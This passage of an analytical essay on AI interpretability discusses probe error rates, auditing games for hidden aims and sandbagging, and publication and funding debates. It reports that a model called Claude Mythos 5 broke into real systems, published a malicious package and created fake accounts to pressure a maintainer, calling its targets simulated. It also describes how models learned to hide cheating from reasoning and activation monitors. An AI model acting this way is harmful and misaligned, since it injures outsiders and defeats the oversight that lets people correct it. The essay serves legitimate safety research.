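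The case for holism starts from how language models represent a word's meaning, which is through its relations to other words. Words with similar meanings have nearby vectors. Researchers treat two models as capturing the same meaning if a word has the same nearest neighbours in both, even when the vectors have different lengths and their individual numbers have nothing in common. Grindrod argues that holism is compatible with the discovery of SAE features as long as the features are countable. If "countable" means that there must be a definite number of features, feature splitting in wider SAEs is a problem.

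Grindrod's argument is about meaning, but a similar worry applies to mechanisms. A direction in the residual stream affects the output only because later components read from it, and the same direction in another model might represent something unrelated. Features can still be real and have functions, just as a heart has a function even though it can pump blood only as part of a body.

Geiger and colleagues take a similar view of what it means for part of a network to represent something. The part has to carry information about a property, the network has to use that information, and the part has to be capable of misrepresenting the property. Probes can test for the information, and interventions can test whether the network uses it. To test for misrepresentation, researchers can look at the model's natural mistakes. If a feature represents France and fires by mistake on a question about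 the capital of Belgium, the model should tend to answer "Paris".

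## From explaining one behaviour to vouching for a whole model

Suppose a feature passes all these tests, and researchers are sure that it makes a model lie to users in certain conversations. This shows that the model can lie, but a company about to release it wants to know that it won't. No single finding can show that. Researchers would have to explain every mechanism in the model, including those nobody has thought to look for.

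Interpretability once seemed the most promising way to get such an account. If researchers fully understand a mechanism, they can predict what it will do on inputs they have never tried, whereas a test conversation shows only what happened in that conversation. But a model could contain a harmful mechanism that the account leaves out. SAEs leave part of the activations unexplained, and attribution graphs often give little insight. For now, companies have to rely on imperfect detectors and a limited number of trials.

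### False alarms and clean records

A probe that detects 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would look excellent on a test set with equal numbers of each. Now suppose a company runs it on a million responses, of which 1 in 10,000 is deceptive.

| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the probe | 99 | 9,999 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flags, about 1%, are right. For half of them to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

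The probe is still useful if someone can check the flags, because it cuts a million responses to about 10,000 and misses only one deceptive response. A second detector with the same error rates would raise the share of correct flags to about 50% if its errors were independent of the first one's. Two probes trained on the same activations probably wouldn't make independent errors.

Anthropic faced an extreme version of this problem in 2026, when it searched its records for tests in which a Claude model had reached the real internet and broken into outsiders' systems. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Automated review makes it practical to check millions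 of mostly irrelevant flags, but counting the incidents it finds doesn't measure how many it missed.

Trials without a failure have their own limits. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure at all is $(1-p)^n$. For a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 trials, this is

$$(1-0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05.$$

A company that sees no failures in 3,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would still produce 10,000 failures a day. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

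The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the conversations the model will have after release. A model trained to misbehave only when it sees a certain password would pass any number of trials without the password. Rewording one scenario 3,000 times also doesn't produce 3,000 independent trials. A model that recognises tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did, may behave better in them than elsewhere.

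### Looking for planted aims

An auditing game measures how well investigators can find a flaw that was deliberately trained into a model. One team trains the model, and others examine it without knowing what the flaw is. Since the organisers know the flaw, they can score the investigators, which is impossible with an ordinary model.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams the model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams discovered the aim. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. But the successful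 teams could also read the training data, so their success doesn't show that they needed to look inside the model.

AuditBench compares the tools separately and more carefully. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

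The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which didn't use activations, raised this to 58.0%. It had another language model write many opening passages, which the model under investigation then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Steering the model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, partly because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent then pursued false leads.

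The usefulness of the internal tools depended on how the models were trained. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all of them not to confess, using either examples of evasive answers alone or a method that also penalised confessions. The table shows the average effect of adding one of five internal tools, including SAEs, activation oracles and steering vectors.

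| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples only | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Examples only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Confessions also penalised | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Confessions also penalised | −3.8 points |

The tools helped only with the models that were easiest to audit, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to use them as a defence against a model that hides its aims well.

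Sometimes a tool found relevant evidence and the agent failed to use it. In a model that cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code, the SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. The SAE was more useful with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified that behaviour in eight of 16 investigations with the SAE, compared with one with chat alone, but in 14 with activation oracles and 15 with the best methods that used only the model's text. A more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence, so these results partly reflect Haiku 4.5's ability as an investigator.

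Barez and colleagues cite another study in which activation oracles gave auditing agents no clear advantage. Natural language autoencoders helped agents in the reward-model game, but that game tested only one model with one planted aim, and AuditBench shows that results can vary a lot with the training method.

Every model in these games has a hidden problem, so an investigator who suspects every model never raises a false alarm. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a game that also penalised false alarms. The investigators had to detect sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team trained two models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. Three other models performed normally, but the team gave them odd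 habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified one of the five models correctly. They had flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the sandbaggers. Linear probes for deception did better than reading transcripts and correctly identified one sandbagger, but the odd habits also triggered them. The investigators found the results hard to trust because they had no good way to calibrate the probes on unfamiliar models.

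In a second phase, the investigators could also train the models, and they got two of the five right. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. Harmless models sometimes improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. A developer that only wants an accurate measure of a model's abilities may not need that proof, since it can fine-tune every model before testing it. UK AISI examined ten detection methods, some after the game, when the answers were known. The game had only one team of investigators and a few models, so we can't estimate from it how often any of these methods would work.

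Audits have done better when the model doesn't conceal its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. This result is compatible with a fairly poor method, since one that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time. The saboteurs also had no training in concealment. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports an earlier test in which an agent found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations with a model. Internal tools have to improve on baselines like this one to be worth using.

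All these experiments use flaws deliberately trained into a model. Such training changes a small and fairly readable part of the model's activations, so a flaw that develops gradually during ordinary training may be harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations by changing prompts, says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will also help with natural ones.

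### The 2026 incident investigations

Anthropic's researchers could study naturally occurring misbehaviour in the four incidents in the company's records. All four took place during cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security firm's live database. In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly called the environment a simulation. In its first report, in July, Anthropic accepted this as what the model believed. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such a strong claim based only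 on the model's statements.

Researchers used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and the template lens to look for a difference between what Mythos 5 wrote and what it represented internally. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in a large body of text. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The model's reasoning explicitly referred to a simulation at 234 points. At 44 of these (19%), an NLA description indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text didn't. In one example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, while the NLA described a real one.

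This is suggestive, but the environment was real, and an NLA that guessed from context would have given the same answer. To interpret the 19%, we would need to know how often NLAs describe a simulated environment as real.

The researchers also asked Mythos 5 about its actions at many points in the transcript. In 2,430 answers, it described its actions as harmless and the environment as simulated. The NLA descriptions for 103 of these answers (4%) repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, and one referred to "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so the description may only summarise that text.

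In another incident, an unreleased research model broke into the systems of unrelated companies. When asked later, it said in 225 of 300 answers that it wouldn't proceed against real targets, but in 210 of those it carried on, usually by arguing that its targets were simulated. Ten of the 210 showed a stable sign of rationalisation, while none of the answers in which the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped did. If those were the remaining 15 answers, the difference means little, because even if 5% of such answers showed the sign, there would be about an even chance of finding none in a group of 15.

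Experiments on the model's behaviour gave clearer results. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original transcript, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but the preceding context had biased its interpretation.

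The researchers then replayed the moment before the model committed to uploading the package, this time with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted against the target in about 45% of replays either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the model was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

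Anthropic describes the interpretability results for Mythos 5 as inconclusive on their own. It puts more trust in the chain of thought and the model's answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Anthropic could not trace the misbehaviour to a single root cause in training. Its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and they had never included the kind of situation in which the model failed, a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of realism and no permitted solution.

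The incident also shows why better internal monitors would be valuable. When Anthropic later tested new monitors that read the chain of thought, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because they relied on the model's own reasoning that the environment was simulated.

The UK AISI case came from a separate test in July 2026, in which internet access was deliberately enabled. UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs and calls its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer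 into accepting it.

A mistaken belief that nobody real was involved doesn't seem to explain this attack. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attack rate in replays didn't fall when the researchers told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Replays can rule out explanations in this way, but it would take a mechanistic explanation to show what happened inside the model to make it attack despite being able to recognise the harm.

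### Competing goals for the field

Amodei's essay set out Anthropic's ambitious goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". In the longer run, he hoped for something like a brain scan that would very likely find a model's tendencies to lie or seek power and its vulnerabilities to jailbreaks. He was willing to bet that within five to ten years interpretability could reliably diagnose even very advanced models, but he feared that extremely capable AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

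With 2027 about to begin, the published evidence falls well short of the nearer goal. It is also hard to judge what would meet that goal, because "most" problems can only be counted against a list of all of them. Auditing games have such a list only because their designers plant the problems.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that mechanistic interpretability has the wrong goal. They think complex systems are hard to explain briefly, and that a model with a terabyte of weights may have no description that is both short enough for a person to understand and accurate enough to be useful. They would rather study models from the top down, starting with large-scale patterns in their representations.

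Their argument works best against the hope of explaining a whole model. Parts of a model can still be simple, as the circuit for closing quotation marks was, and some large systems follow simple laws even when nobody can track all their parts. A gas, for example, has a temperature. But a short description is usually short because it leaves out exceptions, such as rare harmful behaviours. So top-down methods are also unlikely to prove that a model is safe.

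Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal in the year before December 2025. Nanda considers robust guarantees from interpretability unrealistic but thinks partial understanding already helps. The team's post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents the steering of Sonnet 4.5 as a prime example of useful work, because a simple intervention partly repaired a safety test that had stopped being informative.

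The team's reasoning came largely from its experience with SAEs, which it had spent much of 2024 improving. It measured progress by how well an SAE reconstructed activations with a given number of active features, and these scores went up. But the researchers couldn't say what a lower but nonzero error meant, or how low the error had to be. They learned more from practical tests, such as using SAE probes to detect harmful requests.

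Nanda and colleagues now recommend that researchers choose a "proxy task", a measurable problem whose solution they would accept as real progress towards making advanced AI safe. Researchers should then try the simplest method first, whether or not it counts as mechanistic interpretability. The team accepts that reverse engineering might succeed with more time and investment.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey describes a similar change by Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand models fully by breaking them into components, but over the previous year it moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within six to 18 months. It now wants to detect misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in writing and find the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing basic research on how models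 think and generalise.

Most of the reasons concern what newer models can do and have done. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so methods that rely only on text may miss more. The cybersecurity incidents created a need to investigate what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If researchers understood why, they might be able to anticipate where training will fail.

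Some researchers think these changes give up too much. One objection to DeepMind's new approach is that major discoveries rarely come from people who choose projects by their expected use. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would lead to, and a requirement to show results within ten years might have discouraged them. Others reply that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that these can reduce the risks of AI substantially even if nobody ever fully solves alignment.

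Cammarata defends ambitious work on different grounds, arguing that if neurons are mostly readable, researchers can experiment directly on a network's neurons and circuits at the scale that AI agents now allow. Auditing games could test this claim. If reading neurons reveals how a model works, it should help investigators find well-concealed aims, including in the models where AuditBench's other internal tools made the investigating agent less successful.

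## Whether interpretability research is a public good

Advocates of interpretability often call it a public good, meaning that everyone gains if researchers learn to find hidden problems in AI models. Economists use the term more strictly, for things that one party can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can easily stop others from using. Street lighting meets both conditions because a lamp lights the road as well for ten walkers as for one, and its owner can't switch it off only for those who haven't paid.

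Interpretability research produces some things that pass both tests, but it also depends on things that fail one or both.

| | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can the owner exclude others? |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | No | Only before publication |
| Software | No | Yes, until release |
| Trained feature dictionaries | No | Yes, until release |
| Compute | Yes | Yes |
| Internals of closed models | Somewhat, because supervised access takes staff and equipment | Yes |

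Published papers are the part of interpretability research closest to a public good like street lighting, since any number of laboratories can use the formula for the Jacobian lens at once. But its developers could have kept the formula secret, so a finding becomes a public good only if somebody publishes it.

Software and feature dictionaries (the sets of directions that SAEs and transcoders learn) are files that cost almost nothing to copy. Their owners can still keep them private or charge for access, so economists would call them club goods, like a film streaming service. Each dictionary also describes only one model, so one made for Gemma is no use for studying Claude. Anyone who can't run Claude would get little use from a dictionary made for it.

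Compute is a private good, because two researchers can't use the same hour on the same chip. Governments can give it away. For example, the US National Science Foundation funds the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets researchers experiment remotely on the internals of large open-weight models. Its users don't pay, but they share a limited number of machines.

The internals of a closed model are harder to classify. Many people could study copies of the same weights without interfering with each other. But a company that worries about theft will give only a few outsiders access, and each of them takes up staff time, compute and perhaps a desk in a secure office.

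### Why laboratories build too little

Suppose a tool costs 10 to build and is worth 3 to each of five laboratories. The tool is worth 15 to them together, so it is worth building. But a laboratory that built it alone would pay 10 for something worth 3 to it, so none of them builds it.

The five laboratories could pay 2 each, and each would gain 1. But a laboratory that expects the others to go ahead without it does better by refusing, because it gets the full 3 without paying. If one refuses, the other four can still pay 2.5 each and gain 0.5. If two refuse, the remaining three would have to pay 10 for something worth a total of 9 to them, and the project fails. An agreement that nobody pays unless all five do would remove the incentive to refuse, because a laboratory that refused would get no tool.

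A large laboratory might value the tool at 12 and build it alone, but only for its own models. Adapting it to the other four laboratories' models might cost another 4 and be worth 3 to each of them, or 12 in total, but the builder would have no reason to pay for it.

Charging for access can also solve the problem. A start-up could build the tool for 10, charge each of five laboratories 2.5 and make a profit of 2.5. But a university group that valued the tool at 1 would not buy access at that price, even though giving it access would cost almost nothing.

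So far, the example includes only the tool's value to laboratories. If it were worth 1 to each of them and 20 to the public, the laboratories wouldn't build it even if they cooperated perfectly, because together they would pay 10 to gain 5. This is the best argument for funding interpretability with public or charitable money, but it holds only if the tools make AI safer.

### What laboratories share and what they keep

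Laboratories give away a good deal of their interpretability work. Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope release, in 2024, contained more than 400 SAEs. The company estimated that training them took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B. Few universities could have paid for that, but anyone can now download the result. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers every size of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and adds transcoders. The release looks generous because DeepMind had already made SAE research a lower priority by then, but the company may also have found the tools easier to give away if it no longer expected an advantage from them.

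Anthropic's library for circuit tracing came out in May 2025. Members of its fellows programme built it with Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia. Users can make and share attribution graphs on Neuronpedia without writing code. For the J++ lens, Anthropic released the code, the fitted lenses and an interactive demonstration on Neuronpedia that uses the open model Qwen3.6 27B. Outsiders can therefore test the method, but they cannot test the results on Claude.

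Anthropic has published detailed findings from its transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it has not released the transcoder or the model's weights. In 2024, OpenAI released its SAEs for GPT-2, but for GPT-4 it released only a viewer for a selection of the features it had found. Outsiders cannot tell how much these companies have learned but not published.

Start-ups also share some of their work and sell the rest. In January 2025, Goodfire released SAEs for two Llama models, one with 70 billion parameters. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is gaming its reward, and links to a full paper that anyone can read. Goodfire now also sells a platform called Silico, which gives customers a convenient way to do such work.

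Goodfire benefits from other people's openness too. Ai2, a non-profit institute, publishes its training data and code as well as its weights. It describes how Goodfire used these materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, which would be impossible with the weights alone.

### Who pays

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay for their own interpretability teams, partly for commercial reasons. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage" in industries that value explanations, and told competitors who disliked this to invest more themselves. He gave the example of mortgage decisions, which lenders must by law be able to explain. A company has more reason to fund research when it can keep the results from rivals, so the prospect of private gain can increase total spending even as it reduces sharing.

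Amodei also wanted more academics to join the field, arguing that much of the work doesn't need huge computing resources. That is true of studying small models or reusing existing dictionaries, but not of training new dictionaries for a large model.

Governments have begun to contribute. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the defence research agency DARPA lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Science Foundation. The plan set no budget for the programme. In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, a fund of £15 million at launch that lists interpretability among its research areas. Amodei thought it too early for governments to require companies to scan their models, because nobody could yet specify the test, but he wanted them to require companies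 to disclose how they use interpretability before release.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million on a 2025 call for proposals in technical AI safety. Several of the call's 21 research areas concerned interpretability.

Investors have put far more into a single start-up, Goodfire. It raised $50 million in 2025 in a round led by Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic among the investors. It raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). These sums aren't directly comparable with research grants, because they also pay for product development and sales, including work on models for biology and robotics. But they suggest that the market will supply plenty of interpretability where customers will pay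 for it. Grants matter more for work that is hard to sell, such as replications, negative results and free dictionaries.

### Goodfire's researchers at OpenAI

OpenAI considered buying Goodfire in 2026. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*, the talks took place while OpenAI's staff were investigating how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Goodfire remained independent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could do more good on its own.

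Goodfire will place researchers inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Goodfire as one of four outside partners, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. According to the passage on Goodfire, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Goodfire will use its own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are chiefly for OpenAI's researchers to use in making safety improvements, but Goodfire will also publish "learnings and findings" as the work goes on.

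Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help but thinks it looks like contract work. That seems fair, because the company under study is also the main audience. The other partners' terms seem closer to those of an outside inspector. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. They will publish two reports, and by Mowshowitz's account OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review the company's internal alignment tests.

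None of the four partners gets everything OpenAI had promised. Altman had said that outside researchers would have "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. The partners may see unfinished models, source code and training data, but only what OpenAI and the assessor agree each assessment needs.

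In economic terms, this access is a club good with very few members, and what the public gets depends on what those members publish. The arrangement still spreads knowledge in a way that a purchase of Goodfire might not have. Goodfire, which is partly funded by Anthropic, will learn from OpenAI's models and can apply that experience elsewhere, as far as confidentiality allows.

### Capability gains

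Something can pass both economic tests for a public good and still be harmful. Air pollution, for example, reaches everyone, and one person's breathing it leaves no less for others. If a published finding about how models work helps companies build more powerful models before anyone can make them safe, the resulting harm spreads as freely as the benefits.

The standard example is *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022), a paper on state-space models, which process text by updating a running summary of fixed size. This takes less computation than attention on long texts, but the models predicted language less well than transformers. Fu and colleagues used two small artificial tasks to find out why. One, drawn from Anthropic's work on induction heads (components that continue a repeated sequence), required a model to recall which token had followed a special marker earlier in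 the sequence. The other, an older test called associative recall, required it to look up the value paired with a given key.

Existing state-space models did poorly on these two tasks, so Fu and colleagues designed a layer called H3 that could remember a token and compare it with later ones. It matched attention on both. A model with 125 million parameters that combined H3 with two attention layers predicted web text better than a transformer of the same size. Larger hybrid models of this kind generated text 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. Mamba, a widely used later architecture, builds on H3.

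A discovery about the inside of transformers helped researchers design a competing architecture, though how much it helped is less clear. The associative recall task tests a similar skill and didn't come from interpretability, so Fu and colleagues might have found the same weakness without knowing about induction heads.

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, published on November 2, 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra edit the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, to make it better at maths. Astra changed roughly 130,000 weights, or 0.016% of the total, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra also tripled the model's score on a test of following instructions.

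Astra used a fairly simple form of interpretability. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains that Qwen often gets stuck repeating the same lines, and that when it does, its residual stream shifts in a consistent direction. Astra found this direction and edited two layers to push the opposite way. This is close to steering, except that the change is permanently in the weights. Barry found that an ordinary steering vector did the same job, and that a standard optimisation method could choose the edits in a couple of minutes while changing an eighth as many weights.

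The size of the gain depends on the comparison. In the experiment, Qwen wrote out long reasoning before each answer. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent test that switched this "thinking" mode off, which is Qwen's default setting.

| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 score | Answers cut off at the token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original, thinking on | 7.9% | 93.0% |
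| Edited, thinking on | 48.1% | 33.1% |
| Original, thinking off | 44–52% | – |

Anyone could therefore have got about the same score by keeping the default. When Astra edited Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in loops, the score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Takehi and colleagues accept that the edit to Qwen removed an obstacle to an ability the model already had.

Even that took a lot of work. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that the best attempt lasted 20.3 hours, including nearly five lost to a service outage, and included 80 runs of Python code. Honnibal (2026) objects in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that the announcement doesn't clearly separate this experiment from others in which Astra worked from the raw weights of tiny networks without tools. In those experiments, Astra could tell which of several simple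 games a network of about 17,000 weights had learned to play.

Secrecy at the leading laboratories wouldn't have prevented much of this. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) repeated part of the no-tools work with an open model on a personal computer. He also cites Sean Goedecke's view that Astra fixed Qwen by the steps a human researcher would have taken. Still, the episode shows that an AI system can carry out such a repair largely by itself. Maxime Fournes, who leads the campaign group Pause AI, fears that successful weight editing will speed up dangerous progress. That worry would be much stronger if the method added new abilities to a large model. People could also misuse interpretability tools to weaken the safeguards of a model with public weights.

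### When to publish

*Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, begins with the case for openness. Alignment is probably hard enough to need many people building on one another's results, and newcomers without connections can learn only from what others publish. Publication also brings researchers recognition and criticism. The case against publishing is that a better understanding of neural networks often suggests ways to improve them, and *Hungry Hungry Hippos* was a recent example.

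In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan conclude that no single rule fits all interpretability work, and that the decision should depend on how much a result helps alignment compared with capabilities. They recommend publishing results with little capability potential widely and first showing those with more to a small group of trusted people and organisations. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took a similar position that year in *If Interpretability Research Goes Well, It May Get Dangerous*. He supported the field but wanted researchers to keep their work closed if it gave them insights that could significantly advance the most capable models.

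The proposal works best when researchers can predict how others will use a result. With induction heads, they would have had to guess that describing a copying mechanism would help someone design a rival to attention. A trusted group would also need expertise in building models, and many people with that expertise work for the companies that would gain most from seeing results early. Restricting results to such a group could give those companies an advantage and deny everyone else the safety benefits.

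For most of the work described so far, the case for publishing seems stronger than the case for withholding. Fitting a dictionary to a finished model or showing that a probe fails on new data gives little obvious help to someone designing a better model. But a method that reliably found and removed the causes of a large model's mistakes would serve safety and capability equally well. Under Hobbhahn and Chan's rule, publishing it would require caution, although the rule doesn't settle how long to wait or who should decide.

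### The sceptics and false assurance

Some critics doubt that the field has enough safety value to justify any of these risks. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made the broadest attack in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), arguing that the field was attracting too much of the available talent and that auditing a model for deception was out of reach. Segerie also warned that interpretability could create a false sense of control. A company might release a dangerous model because its interpretability tools had found nothing wrong, or answer regulators' safety questions with attractive diagrams.

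Stephen Casper made a more practical criticism in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023). Casper argued that researchers too often explained toy examples and too seldom showed that engineers could do anything useful with the results. He wanted tests that compared interpretability tools with other methods.

Several later results supported the critics, including the poor performance of SAE probes and of the internal tools in AuditBench. When Google DeepMind turned to proxy tasks, it adopted much of what Casper had asked for.

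Defenders can point to successes that came after these essays, such as the discovery of the faulty training data behind Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies and the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They can also argue that the alternatives, behavioural tests and written reasoning, are becoming less informative. These are good reasons to keep some people working on internals, but they don't show how many people should do so.

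Openness probably does more to prevent false assurance than to create it, because the greater danger is a company announcing a clean result from a tool nobody else can examine. Chanin and colleagues relied on Gemma Scope to discover absorption, and Kantamneni and colleagues relied on it for their probe comparisons. If DeepMind had kept Gemma Scope's dictionaries private, outsiders would have had only the company's account of how well they worked.

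### Training against the tools

Publication could also make a tool less useful. As Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022), "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." For example, if a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception, training may make the model more honest, or it may teach the model to deceive in ways the probe misses.

Suppose a probe catches 90 of a model's 100 deceptive answers, and the developer trains the model until the probe catches none. Of those 90 answers, perhaps 60 become honest and 30 stay deceptive in a form the probe can't detect. Together with the 10 the probe always missed, that leaves 40 deceptive answers. The training reduced deception, but a developer relying on the probe could wrongly conclude that none remains.

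OpenAI researchers saw something like this in a model's written reasoning. When they penalised the model for writing that it planned to cheat, it kept cheating and often stopped mentioning the plan (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, 2025). Similar pressure can also defeat probes that read a model's activations. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Bailey, Serrano and colleagues found that deliberate optimisation could often reduce the share of harmful cases a probe caught from 100% to zero.

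Training against a probe is what ruins it, and a developer can do that without publishing the probe. One company's training on its model also doesn't affect another company's probe for a different model. Publication matters more when it encourages many developers to train against the same general method, or when future models learn from published papers how their monitors work. The simplest protection is to keep some detectors out of training and use them only for checking. If findings from Goodfire's monitoring work at OpenAI feed back into training, somebody will need a separate way to check whether the model improved or merely became harder to interpret.

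If a detector is secret, the public can't check whether it works. A developer could publish the general method and its error rates on other models, then let independent assessors examine the detector it uses. The assessors would need enough access to test the detector properly and the right to publish an unfavourable verdict. Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI partly meet these conditions, because Apollo can say which questions it couldn't assess and how any redactions affect its conclusions.

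## What outsiders can learn from released weights

Outside assessors need a company's permission to study the internals of a closed model, but anyone can download an open-weight model and experiment on it. Supporters of open-weight models often compare them to open-source software, whose code anyone can read. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that 24 other organisations also signed, argues that open-source software has shown transparency can be more secure than secrecy, and that the same may be true of AI. The comparison works fairly well for what people can do with weights, but people can learn much less from reading weights than from reading code.

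### Reading code and testing weights

Suppose a shop's refund program rejects any claim above £100. A programmer can find the line that sets the limit, change it to £200 and search the code for anything else that depends on it. If the shop instead uses a language model that learned the limit in training, there is no such line. An engineer could try claims of different sizes, find activations that track the amount and fine-tune the model to accept larger claims. The engineer could then test whether this worked on particular claims, but nobody could read the new weights to see what else had changed.

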